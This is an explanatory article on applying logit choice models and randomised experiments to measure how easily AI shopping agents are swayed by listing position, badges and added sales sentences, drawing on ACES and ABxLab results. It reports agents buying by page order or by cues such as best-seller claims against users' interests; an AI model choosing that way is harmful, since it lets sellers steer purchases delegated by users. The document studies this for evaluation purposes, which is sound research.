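# Measuring how easily an AI agent's choices can be manipulated, using discrete choice models

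## Choice experiments and the random utility model

Discrete choice models describe statistically how a decision-maker picks one option from a limited set, such as one route to work or one brand of toothpaste. Economists have used them since the 1970s to estimate how much each feature of an option affects the choice. Since 2025, researchers have also fitted them to AI agents, systems that run on a large language model and choose among options on a user's behalf. A user might send such an agent to buy an office lamp and never see the page where it found one. Sellers and shop owners can reorder or reword that page or add badges to it, which may lead the agent to choose a different lamp. Researchers can use discrete choice models to estimate how much each of these changes affects the agent's choice. It is harder to establish whether these estimates measure how easily the agent can be manipulated.

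### One trial

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site called ACES and collected data from many trials in which an AI agent chose one product. The page shows eight listings from one product category in two rows of four. Each listing has a picture, a title, a price, an average star rating and a number of reviews, and some also have a badge such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". The agent receives a screenshot of the page and instructions to act as a personal shopping assistant for a user with no particular requirements, judging what would work well for a typical person. It explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart, and the software records the choice. The team ran these trials in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since superseded.

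The choice set is the set of options the agent sees in one trial, here the eight listings. In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a standard textbook, Train requires the options in a choice set to be mutually exclusive, finite in number, and to include everything the decision-maker could choose. The ACES page meets these conditions well enough, but if an agent declines to buy anything, the set is incomplete unless the analyst counts "no purchase" as a ninth option.

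Price, star rating and number of reviews are attributes, meaning properties of the item itself that can matter to the user. A listing's place in the grid, the wording of its title and the choice of photograph are presentation features, as long as the item stays the same. A cue is a sentence, badge or image element, such as "Only 3 remaining", that someone adds to a listing and that may sway the choice.

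The simplest summary of many trials is the selection rate, the share of trials in which the agent chooses a given option, or an option with a given feature. Over 1,000 trials in which only the positions changed, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The watch's price, brand and photograph could each explain this difference, and selection rates alone are not enough to separate their effects.

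### Utility with a random part

A random utility model assumes that each option has a total value, its utility, and that the chooser takes the option with the highest. The analyst sees only some of what goes into that value, so the model splits it in two:

U(j) = V(j) + ε(j)

Here V(j) is the systematic utility of option j and depends on what the analyst has recorded about it. The error ε(j) is a random term that stands for everything else. Systematic utility is usually a weighted sum of the recorded features:

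V(j) = β₁·x₁(j) + β₂·x₂(j) + β₃·x₃(j) + …

For a lamp, x₁ might be the price, x₂ the rating, and x₃ a 1 if the lamp is first on the page and a 0 otherwise. The betas are the weights the analyst wants to estimate. For an AI agent, utility is only a score that the analyst constructs to reproduce the agent's picks, and it does not imply that the agent feels satisfaction.

Models of probabilistic choice began in psychology, where Louis Thurstone published one in 1927 and Duncan Luce published another in 1959. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists treated choice as random in itself, so the same person facing the same options may choose differently on different occasions. The economist Daniel McFadden gave the model its economic form in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*,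 a 1972 Berkeley working paper that became a book chapter in 1974. In his version, each person's choice is deterministic, and the randomness comes from what the analyst doesn't know about people's tastes and circumstances.

Both interpretations of randomness apply to an AI agent, and the algebra is the same for both. Language models normally produce text by sampling from a probability distribution, so an agent can see the same page twice and choose a different lamp each time, which is randomness in the psychologists' sense. The analyst also leaves much unrecorded, such as the look of a photograph, which is randomness in McFadden's sense.

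### From errors to probabilities

To get from utilities to probabilities, the model needs a distribution for the errors. McFadden used the Gumbel distribution, also called the type I extreme value distribution, with an independent draw for each option. The probability that a Gumbel error falls below c is exp(−exp(−c)). The distribution's density looks something like a normal bell curve with a longer right tail.

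With two options, option 1 wins when V(1) + ε(1) exceeds V(2) + ε(2), which is to say when ε(2) falls below ε(1) + V(1) − V(2). For any fixed value of ε(1), the Gumbel formula gives the probability of that event directly. The remaining step is to average over all the values that ε(1) could take. This means solving an integral, and for the Gumbel the integral has an exact solution:

P(1) = exp(V(1)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2))]

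Going from two options to eight takes one more fact, which Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, sets out in lecture notes: the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is again a Gumbel variable. The seven rivals of any one lamp therefore behave like a single rival, whose systematic utility is the logarithm of the sum of their exp(V) terms. The two-option result then applies a second time and yields the general formula, with the sum running over every option k in the choice set:

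P(j) = exp(V(j)) / Σ exp(V(k))

This is the conditional logit model, in which choice probabilities are proportional to exponentiated systematic utility. Only differences in utility matter, because adding a constant to every V leaves the probabilities unchanged. Luce had derived the same form without random error terms, from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA). The main advantage of the Gumbel distribution is convenience. With normally distributed errors, the integral has no closed-form solution, and for more than a few options the analyst has to approximate it by simulation.

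Imbens and Wooldridge (2007), in *Discrete Choice Models*, give an example with three restaurants in Berkeley. Systematic utility falls by 0.2 for each dollar of price and rises by 2 for each point of quality. Chez Panisse ($95, quality 10) has a utility of 1, Lalime's ($80, quality 9) has 2, and the Bongo Burger ($5, quality 2) has 3. These utilities give shares of about 9%, 24% and 67%. Each extra unit of utility multiplies a restaurant's share relative to the others by e, or about 2.7.

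### Two lamps

The same arithmetic works for an agent choosing between two lamps. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the agent's weights are −0.05 per dollar of price, 2 per star of rating, and 0.6 for being first on the page. Lamp A costs $30, has 4.6 stars and is second on the page. Lamp B costs $24, has 4.4 stars and is first.

- V(A) = −0.05 × 30 + 2 × 4.6 + 0 = 7.7
- V(B) = −0.05 × 24 + 2 × 4.4 + 0.6 = 8.2

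Lamp B's deterministic utility is 0.5 higher than lamp A's. The agent buys lamp A with probability exp(7.7) / [exp(7.7) + exp(8.2)], or 38%, and lamp B with probability 62%.

If the two lamps swap positions on the page and nothing else changes, V(A) rises to 8.3, V(B) drops to 7.6, and the probability that the agent buys lamp A rises to 67%. With no position effect, lamp A would lead by 0.1 on price and rating, and the agent would buy it 52% of the time. Because the lamps are nearly tied on these attributes, whoever sets their order on the page largely decides which one the agent buys.

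### Reading a weight

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. In the conditional logit, the logarithm of the odds between two options is simply the difference in their systematic utilities:

ln [P(j) / P(k)] = V(j) − V(k)

If a feature has weight b, one more unit of it therefore adds b to the option's log-odds against each other option. This multiplies the odds by e^b, which is called the odds ratio. The weight of 0.6 on first position corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8.

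The odds ratio is the same whatever the option's starting probability, but the change in probability depends on that starting point. Glasgow's *Interpreting Discrete Choice Models* illustrates this with a yes-or-no choice in which the feature has a weight of 1 and everything else is at zero. Raising the feature from −1 to 0 increases the probability by about 23 percentage points, while raising it from 1 to 2 increases it by only about 15.

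A short formula covers the case that matters most for cues, in which one option alone gains a feature of weight b and the rest of the page stays as it was. Let p be the option's old probability. The new feature multiplies the option's exp(V) by e^b and leaves every other term in the sum alone. Dividing top and bottom by the old sum gives the new probability:

p′ = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b)

Allouah and colleagues apply this formula to their estimates. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge had a weight of 1.06, which nearly triples the odds of purchase. If the agent would buy a product 10% of the time without the badge, it would buy it 24.3% of the time with the badge. The table applies the formula to some round numbers.

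| Weight b | Odds ratio e^b | From 5% | From 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 1.9% | 3.9% | 26.9% | 76.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 8.0% | 15.5% | 62.2% | 93.7% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 12.5% | 23.2% | 73.1% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 28.0% | 45.1% | 88.1% | 98.5% |

Applying the formula to positions needs care, because a listing can move to first place only if another listing leaves it. In the lamp example, a badge of weight 0.6 on lamp A in second place would raise its probability from 38% to 52%, as the formula predicts. First place has the same weight, but moving lamp A there raised its probability to 67%, because lamp A gained 0.6 and lamp B lost 0.6, shifting the difference between their utilities by 1.2.

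The size of a weight also depends on the attribute's units. Claude Sonnet 4's weight on star rating was 4.9 per whole star, compared with 1.06 for the badge, but few competing products on a page differ by a whole star. A tenth of a star adds 0.49 to a product's utility, less than half as much as the badge.

### Conditional and multinomial

Heckman distinguishes two closely related models, the conditional logit and the multinomial logit. In a conditional logit, the features differ between options, but the weights are the same for all of them. For example, each lamp has its own price, but one price weight applies to every lamp. In a multinomial logit, the variables describe the chooser, such as the user's age in a choice between three brands. Their values are therefore the same for every option, and each option has its own weights. Age cannot enter a conditional logit unchanged, because it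 would add the same amount to the utility of every brand and cancel out.

A conditional logit can still include the chooser's characteristics, which makes the multinomial logit a special case of it. For each option except a baseline, Imbens and Wooldridge create a set of variables that equal the chooser's characteristics for that option and zero for all the others. For example, one variable is the chooser's age for brand B and zero for every other brand. These variables differ between options, so the conditional formula applies. Glasgow calls both versions multinomial logit and warns that some researchers use "mixed logit" for a model with both chooser characteristics and option features, although that name also refers to a different model. Since ACES compares listings by their features, Allouah and colleagues fit a conditional logit.

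### Estimating the weights

Nobody can observe an agent's weights directly. Analysts infer them from the recorded picks by maximum likelihood. They start with provisional weights, and the logit formula then gives a probability for each of the eight listings in every trial. From each trial they keep one number, the probability of the listing that the agent in fact bought. The product of these numbers across all trials is the likelihood: how probable the whole record of picks would be if the provisional weights were the true ones. A computer then adjusts the weights until the likelihood is as high as it will go. In practice it adds up logarithms, because a product of thousands of probabilities is too small to handle:

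log-likelihood = sum over all trials of ln P(option bought in that trial)

Suppose that an agent chooses 100 times between two identical lamps and takes the first one 65 times. The model has only one weight to estimate, the weight on being listed first. A weight of 0 makes each pick a coin toss and gives a log-likelihood of −69.3. A weight of 1.5 implies that the agent should take the first lamp 82% of the time, more than the observed 65%, and gives −72.6. The log-likelihood is highest, at −64.7, when the weight is ln(65/35), or about 0.62. The more steeply the log-likelihood falls on either side of this peak, the smaller the standard error. Here the standard error is about 0.21, so 100 trials give only a rough estimate of the weight. A model with many weights requires a search over many dimensions, but the log-likelihood of a conditional logit is concave, so the search will not get stuck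 on a lower peak.

Weights from this method can forecast well. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that his team surveyed travellers in the San Francisco Bay Area before the BART rail system opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden added that the team had been "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses. A model can predict a total accurately even when some of its parts are wrong. That may not matter much to a transport planner, but anyone measuring how strongly a badge influences an agent needs the badge's weight to be right.

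### Why random assignment matters

An ordinary shop's sales records would be a poor source for such a weight. A shop is likely to give its "Overall Pick" badge to lamps that are good and sell well, so an analyst would see agents buying the badged lamps more often but could not tell how much of the difference was due to the badge and how much to the lamps. In the model, the badge would correlate with the error, which contains every aspect of quality that the analyst failed to record. The basic logit model assumes that explanatory variables such as the badge are independent of the unobserved factors, or "exogenous" in Train's terminology.

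An experimenter can make that assumption true by assigning the features at random. For each product category, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page. In each version, the software shuffled the eight listings, put the "Sponsored" tag on one to four of them, gave the "Overall Pick" badge to one without that tag, and put a scarcity notice on one that had neither. It also multiplied each price by a random factor, usually between about 0.75 and 1.35, moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, and scaled the number of reviews. A mediocre lamp was as likely to receive the badge as a good one, so if the agent bought badged lamps more often, the badge was the cause.

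No listing has more than one of the three tags, so a lamp tagged "Overall Pick" is never tagged "Sponsored". Comparing lamps with and without the "Overall Pick" tag would therefore mix its positive effect with the negative effect of "Sponsored". Fitting all the weights together separates the two effects.

Randomisation lets a weight be interpreted causally only for the page layout, prompt and model version tested, and only over the range of prices and ratings that the experiment covered. It does not guarantee that utility is a weighted sum or that the errors are independent Gumbel draws.

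### The question of manipulability

In the lamp example, the agent put a weight of 0.6 on first position, which does not benefit the person who needs a lamp. Weights of this kind might measure how easily an agent can be manipulated. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies the equation U = V + ε to agents that buy for users, and lists among the open problems how far prompting, or changes to the model itself, can steer what these agents choose. A seller usually controls the listing but not the prompt or the model. The weight on a cue in the listing, such as a badge, predicts how adding that cue would change a product's sales at any starting probability. This prediction depends on the choice model's assumptions. The selection rate does not, because an experimenter can count how often the agent buys the lamp with the badge and how often without it.

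## What a selection rate shows and what it hides

When a coin toss decides which lamps on a page get a badge, an experimenter can measure the badge's effect by counting purchases, without a utility function. If the agent buys 18% of the badged lamps and 8% of the others, the difference of 10 percentage points estimates the badge's average effect on that page.

### The average marginal component effect

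Political scientists rely on the same reasoning in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles with randomly drawn attributes. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, asked 311 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. The candidates differed in eight attributes, including religion, income and military service. These attributes allow 186,624 different candidates, but the respondents judged only 1,733 pairs, so most candidates never appeared.

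The researchers therefore looked at one attribute at a time. Take a rich candidate with a particular background and a particular opponent, and find the probability that a voter chooses this candidate. Then make the candidate poor, change nothing else, and subtract the new probability from the old one. Do this for every combination of the other attributes, and average the differences according to how often the experiment produces each combination. The result is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE:

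AMCE = E[Y(rich, rest) − Y(poor, rest)]

Here Y is 1 if the voter chooses the candidate and 0 otherwise, and "rest" covers the candidate's other attributes and all of the opponent's. Nobody can observe the same voter making both choices at once, but if the experimenter draws every attribute independently, the AMCE equals the share of rich candidates that voters chose minus the share of poor candidates they chose.

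This is true whether respondents maximise utility or follow some other rule, such as choosing on one attribute and using a second only to break ties. Hainmueller and colleagues do assume that respondents' earlier choices don't affect later ones, which an experimenter can ensure for an agent by starting every trial with an empty context. They also assume that the order of the profiles makes no difference. That is false for many agents, but if the order is also random, the difference in rates is still a valid average over the orders.

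Researchers often calculate these averages with a linear probability model, an ordinary least-squares regression in which the outcome is 1 for a chosen option and 0 for any other:

Y = a + b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂ + … + error

Each coefficient is a change in probability, so a badge with a coefficient of 0.10 adds 10 percentage points. The model is a sound way to estimate averages, although it can't be literally right, because enough good features would push the probability above 100%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) restates the proof that under independent randomisation each coefficient equals the AMCE, even if preferences are neither linear nor additive.

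### ABxLab

The leading study of this kind on AI agents is *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which covers 17 language models and more than 80,000 trials. Its software, ABxLab, sits between a website and the agent and alters each page before the agent reads it. In each trial, the agent has two products from a test shop open in two browser tabs and is told to visit both tabs and put the best product in the cart. It reads the pages' text but sees no pictures.

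The first round used 50 pairs of products. The products in each pair came from the same category, with ratings at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale and prices at most 50% apart. The team wrote ten cues to go below a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" and a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter. They tested each pair with each cue on the first product, on the second, and on neither, which makes 1,500 configurations. Some cues, such as a notice that a newer version exists, put buyers off. For these, the analysis treats the other product as the one with the cue. For the second round, the team drew new pairs with identical ratings. For the third, they kept those pairs and overwrote the prices to match as well.

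The reported effects are easy to misread. Each trial gives the regression two rows, one per product, so an effect is the gap between the two products' chances of being chosen. An effect of +b points means that the model chooses the product with the feature in (100 + b)/2 percent of trials. GPT-4.1 Nano had an order effect of +88.8 in the original pairs, so it chose the product it viewed first about 94% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an effect of −35.4 and chose that product 32% of the time. The other 15 models had effects between −21 and +23.

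The higher-rated product had an advantage of more than 30 points in 14 of the 17 models, and of 81.2 points in o4 Mini. The cheaper product had a significant advantage of 15 to 34 points in 13 models. The cue effect reached 37.2 points in Claude Sonnet 4, and the Wirecutter recommendation was the most effective text. For six of the models, the team also added a description of the user to the instructions. The cue effect nearly vanished when the user distrusted expert recommendations, and the agents followed the cue almost every time when the user valued them highly. Refitting the main results with a logit gave average effects that correlated at about 0.93 with the linear ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

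Thirty people made 50 choices each from the original pairs. The effects on their choices were 4.0 points for order, 5.0 for rating, 9.4 for price and 9.9 for cues, and only the cue effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. These effects average about 7 points, while the models' averages ranged from about 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to about 31 for Claude Sonnet 4. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured.

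The data do not fully support this conclusion. A user who asks for the best product presumably wants the agent to consider ratings and prices, which make up nearly two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4's total. GPT-4.1 Nano averages only 23 points, so by this measure it is less susceptible than Claude Sonnet 4, even though anyone who controls the tab order can control almost everything it buys. When only cues are counted, nine of the 17 models showed a smaller effect in the original pairs than the human sample did.

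The human figures also pool 30 people, so people who lean in opposite directions cancel out. Pooling the 17 models gives an average order effect of about +5 points, close to the human figure of 4, although the individual models range from −35 to +89. So the human average can't show whether people ignore order or respond to it in different ways. Pooling does not explain the gap in rating effects, which average 48 points for the models and 5 for the people.

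### Starting points and ceilings

A weight multiplies the odds of selection by a fixed factor, so the change in an option's selection rate depends on where that rate started. Claude Sonnet 4's weight of 1.06 on the "Overall Pick" badge raises a selection probability of 10% to 24.3%, 50% to 74.3%, and 95% to 98.2%. The same badge, shown to the same agent, therefore adds about 14, 24 or 3 percentage points.

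Comparing agents by the change in their selection rates can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one experimenter tests an agent whose weight on a badge is 1.06, using products it buys 95% of the time without the badge. Another tests an agent whose weight is 0.5, using products it buys half the time without the badge. The badge raises the first agent's selection rate by 3 percentage points and the second's by 12, so the second agent appears four times as easy to sway even though it responds less to the badge.

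A strong habit can create the same kind of ceiling. GPT-4.1 Nano's cue effect in the original pairs was only 0.5 points, which might mean that it ignores cues or that its preference for the first product leaves them no room to change its choices. In a logit model, an agent with a cue weight of 1.06 and no order effect would show a cue effect of about 49 points. With the same cue weight and a habit of taking the first product 94% of the time, it would show about 13. That is still far more than 0.5, so GPT-4.1 Nano is probably not very sensitive to cues.

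The design of an experiment also limits how large an effect it can measure. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, works out the limits of the AMCE when respondents must pick one of two profiles. If each product independently has a 50% chance of getting a badge, then in half of the pairs both products have it or neither does, so the choice can't depend on the badge. An agent that always follows the badge will buy 75% of the badged products and 25% of the others, so its AMCE is 50 points. In ABxLab's trials with a cue, exactly one product has it, so the same agent would score 100. Effects from the two designs must be converted before they can be compared.

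### Rivals

Selection rates also depend on what else is on the page. If an agent chooses between two identical lamps, adding a badge of weight 1.06 to one of them raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to 74%. On a page of eight identical lamps, the same badge raises that chance from 12.5% to 29%. If the other seven lamps get the badge as well, the chance returns to 12.5%.

An AMCE averages over all the rivals in the experiment, so it changes when the mix of rivals changes. Ganter therefore argues that it generally does not identify preferences. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that researchers could exaggerate an effect by giving more weight to combinations of attributes that favour it. They recommend weighting all combinations equally unless there is a strong reason not to.

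ABxLab includes a small test with three products instead of two. The cue effect was smaller than in pairs for five of the six models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 37.2 to 25.1 points. The logit implies a smaller effect in trios even if the agents are just as easy to sway. If the cue's weight stays constant and the products are otherwise equal, an effect of b in pairs (as a fraction) becomes 2b/(3 − b) in trios. This gives 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 9.4 for GPT-5, whose measured effect was 9.5. The formula is within about three points of the measured effect for five of the six models and off by five for Llama 4 Maverick. With only 20 trios, some of this agreement may be luck.

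### When 50% is not indifference

Counterbalancing means showing each product equally often in each position. It prevents a product from looking popular merely because it was usually first, but it can also make an agent that follows a fixed rule look undecided. If two lamps are each shown first in 50 of 100 trials, an agent that always buys the first lamp will buy each one 50 times. An agent that chooses at random would produce about the same counts.

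A shop that controls the order of products on the page can decide every purchase the first agent makes, but none of the second agent's. Counting choices by position instead of by product reveals this difference, because the first agent takes the lamp listed first in all 100 trials, while the second takes it in about 50. An experimenter who reports only product shares will miss the difference, however many trials there are.

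### Why cues had more effect on matched products

Cues generally had stronger effects in ABxLab when the two products had the same rating and price. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents follow a hierarchy in which they look at ratings first, then at prices if the ratings are equal, and cues matter most when neither separates the products. A logit model could also explain the pattern with a cue of constant weight, because such a cue changes a choice most when the products are nearly tied, and matching their ratings and prices brings them closer to a tie.

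The published averages allow a rough check. The best comparison is between the second and third rounds, because the products were the same and only the prices changed. In the third round, where prices matched, OpenAI's o3 had a cue effect of 48.4 points, meaning it chose the product with the cue in 74.2% of trials. This corresponds to a weight of ln(74.2/25.8), or about 1.06. In the second round, where prices differed, o3 chose the cheaper product about 92% of the time. Putting a cue of weight 1.06 on the cheaper product should raise that to about 97%. Putting it on the more expensive product should raise that product's share from 8% to 21%. On average, o3 should choose the product with the cue in about 59% of trials, an effect of 18 points. The measured effect was 18.7 points.

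The table gives the cue effects in percentage points for seven of the models. The last column repeats the calculation for each of them.

| Model | Original pairs | Ratings matched | Ratings and prices matched | Logit prediction, ratings matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 | 50 |
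| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 | 27 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 1 |

The prediction is good for o3, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and poor for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Some misses are expected, because it assumes that every pair has the same price gap and ignores order. Still, a constant weight accounts for most of the growth for several models. In points, o3's cue effect is more than six times as large in the fully matched pairs as in the original ones, but this does not show that o3 became more suggestible.

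A strict hierarchy would also make cues stronger on matched products, so the table can't rule one out. Another ABxLab test, which varied the size of the price gap, supports something like a hierarchy. Once a product was clearly cheaper, a further discount made little difference. A logit with one fixed weight per dollar would not predict that unless the agent was already close to certain to pick the cheaper product.

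The logit fits order effects less well. In the logit, a positive weight on the first position helps the first product in every pair, regardless of price or rating, so matching the products on ratings or prices can shrink or enlarge an order effect but cannot reverse it. But GPT-5 Mini's order effect went from +6.1 in the original pairs to −16.2 with ratings matched and −27.0 with both ratings and prices matched. The order effects for o4 Mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 also changed from positive to negative.

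Chance could explain these reversals, since none of the four positive effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 1,500 configurations also don't include swapping the order of the two products. If each pair kept the same order throughout, the more attractive product may have come first in more than half of the original pairs. Running every pair in both orders would separate the effect of position from the appeal of the products.

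### Where a rate is the better measure

Some questions are about rates, such as how many more lamps a seller would sell by paying for a badge. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* shows that the AMCE is the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected share of the vote, and by the same logic a difference in selection rates is a change in market share. The difference is a good forecast if the products and rivals in the experiment resemble those in the shop. Answering the seller's question from a weight also requires the starting probabilities.

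Ganter separates questions about the outcome of a choice from questions about the preferences behind it. Ganter found that none of 61 articles with forced-choice conjoint experiments asked purely about outcomes, yet almost all reported AMCEs or something derived from them. Research on agents could easily repeat this mismatch, because how susceptible an agent is is a different question from how much a seller would gain from a badge.

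In *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, Freedman (2008) advises researchers to compare selection rates before fitting any model, because the rates remain valid even when the choice model is wrong. If the model then leads to a different conclusion, he advises them to investigate why.

Even a correct logit formula can give a misleading weight if the analyst omits an important variable. Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, note that such an omission does not bias a difference in means in a randomised trial, but can bias an odds ratio, however large the trial. Suppose a badge has a weight of 2, and an agent buys a certain lamp 10% of the time on half of the pages and 90% on the other half, because the competing products differ. The badge raises these figures to 45.1% and 98.5%, which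 raises the average from 50% to 71.8%. The gain of 21.8 points is correct whether or not the analyst knows there are two kinds of page. But a logit that treats all the pages as alike will estimate the badge's weight at ln(71.8/28.2), or 0.93, less than half its true value.

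## Which influences on a choice count as manipulation

An agent can have good reasons to respond to a cue. If a shop gives its "Overall Pick" badge to lamps that buyers rarely return, an agent that favours badged lamps is serving its user well. Cherep and colleagues present ABxLab as a way to identify when agents are manipulable, and it measures how far cues change an agent's choices. Whether such a change is a fault depends on what the cue indicates about the product and what the user wants, and the record of choices doesn't include that information.

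An influence on a choice can be an attribute, information or a frame. A lamp's price is an attribute. A badge isn't part of the lamp, but it is information if it gives a buyer reason to think better or worse of the lamp. A feature that is neither, such as the lamp's position in a randomly ordered list, is only a frame.

### From a weight to a susceptibility

The case for calling a response a susceptibility has three premises:

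1. The agent's choices respond to a feature f.
2. f carries no information about the options that matters to the user.
3. The user would not want f to count for its own sake.

If all three hold, the agent's choices move for a reason that does nothing for the user.

Experiments directly test only premise 1, and even there it is easy to misidentify the feature. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added one sentence to the description of one of two closely matched products. When prices were equal, GPT-4o, an older model, almost always chose the product with the added sentence, whether that sentence called it a best seller with over 10,000 customers or mentioned a printed serial number. Any extra sentence might have had this effect, so the team ran further trials in which the rival product had a neutral sentence of similar length. The best-seller claim kept most of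 its effect.

One objection to premise 2 is that a choice of words is itself evidence. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, discusses a basketball player who made 40% of his shots and therefore missed 60%. People rate him higher when they read the first figure. They may take "made 40%" to mean he made at least 40%, which allows for a better player, and "missed 60%" to mean he missed at least 60%, which allows for a worse one. Even readers who take the figures as exact can reasonably treat "made 40%" as a sign that he shoots better than is typical, because speakers tend to mention the shots a player made when he does. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, treat two descriptions as informationally equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

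This defence works when the speaker's wording depends on the facts, but a seller has reason to use the flattering wording whatever the facts are. Leong and Lim (2018) found that when speakers and listeners competed, speakers stopped choosing frames according to what was typical, and listeners stopped drawing different inferences from different frames. An agent that reads a sales page as if a helpful friend had written it makes an error those listeners avoided.

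Readers can also notice a hint and discount it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave American adults a report that girls do "just as well as" boys at maths, or the same report with the groups swapped. The first version makes boys the standard of comparison. Among readers who did not say these sentences had influenced their judgement, 77% judged boys naturally better at maths after the first version and 35% after the second. Among those who did, the figures were 51% and 29%.

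The information must also be relevant to the decision. In another of Fisher's examples, a customer rates the fit of a dress more highly after hearing that it is by Givenchy. The name identifies the maker but gives no information about how well the dress fits.

Premise 3 is a claim about the user, who may have unusual preferences. Some people want the lamp that everyone else has, and some would rather not reward advertisers. A user might also be happy for the agent to save time by taking the first acceptable lamp. Saving time is a weak reason in ACES, where the agent sees the whole page at once, but a stronger one for an agent that has to open every listing.

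If two lamps are equally good, the user loses nothing when the agent chooses by position. But a constant weight on position also applies when one lamp is better, and it sometimes makes the agent choose the worse one. Experiments with matched products cannot show this unless they also make the favoured product worse, which is why Buecheler and colleagues went on to raise its price.

Susceptibility, then, is how far an agent's choices move in response to features that should not move them, given the user's interests. Many features deserve some weight but less than the agent gives them, so the definition needs a subtraction:

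s(f) = β(f) − β*(f)

Here β(f) is the weight the agent gives the feature, and β*(f) is the weight that the user's goals and the feature's real information value would justify, measured on the same scale. For a pure frame, β* is zero, so the whole weight is susceptibility. If β lies between zero and β*, the agent is instead neglecting useful information.

Manipulation is an act, and susceptibility makes it possible. An agent that favours lamps with long product codes is susceptible even if no seller has noticed.

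### What economists infer when the frame changes the choice

In the standard economic theory of human choice, a choice depends only on the set of alternatives, A. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add a frame f and write the choice as c(A, f). Their frames include the order of candidates on a ballot and the option that an online shop selects by default. They warn that information relevant to a rational assessment is not a frame. An analyst therefore has to decide whether an influence is relevant in this sense before using the model.

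The model shows how much an observer loses by not recording the frame. Suppose a buyer takes the first acceptable lamp on a list. An observer who sees the lists and the purchases can work out this rule, but one who sees only the purchases will find that the buyer chooses each acceptable lamp on some occasions, as if indifferent between them.

In another of their examples, the buyer chooses the item with the highest i(x)·u(x), where i is the number of advertisements for item x and u is its value to the buyer. With enough advertising, the buyer will choose any item of positive value, so an analyst can learn nothing about u from purchases alone. Taking logarithms turns the product into ln i(x) + ln u(x), which has the same additive form as systematic utility in a logit model. An analyst who records the advertising can estimate its contribution separately.

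Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call such features ancillary conditions and identify them by supposing that the person delegates the decision to somebody else. A red car would still be red, so colour is a feature of the car. The time at which the person would have chosen is a feature of the act of choosing, so it is an ancillary condition. The test suits AI agents because the user really has delegated the decision. The lamp the user receives still has its brightness and price, but no longer has a position on the page. Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, describe frames as inputs that do not affect the buyer's payoff and that the buyer encounters only at the point of sale, so a user who delegates the purchase may never encounter them.

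A badge shown next to a lamp isn't part of the purchase, but it may still be evidence about the lamp. Bernheim and Rangel can accommodate this because they define the options partly by the information available to the chooser. An informative badge therefore changes the options, and only an uninformative badge is an ancillary condition.

They then rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition. If choices conflict, they leave the pair unranked. For a language model, "never" is too strict because a logit gives every option some chance of being chosen. A workable substitute is to require x to beat y more than half the time in every frame. In the earlier two-lamp example, each lamp wins most trials when it is first, so the pair has no ranking. With the same weights and equal prices, a lamp would need an advantage of more than 0.3 stars to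 win most trials in both positions.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, try to recover more. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they must opt in, and 65% do when they must opt out. Each customer faces only one of the two policies. The method needs four assumptions:

- What customers prefer does not depend on the policy.
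- The company assigns policies as good as randomly.
- Anyone who would choose the same way under both policies is choosing what they prefer.
- The default pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.

So 40% would share their data under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% follow the default. Among the customers who choose consistently, 53% (40 out of 75) prefer to share. In the whole population, the proportion who prefer to share is between 40% and 65%. Without the assumption that the default influences everyone in the same direction, it could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

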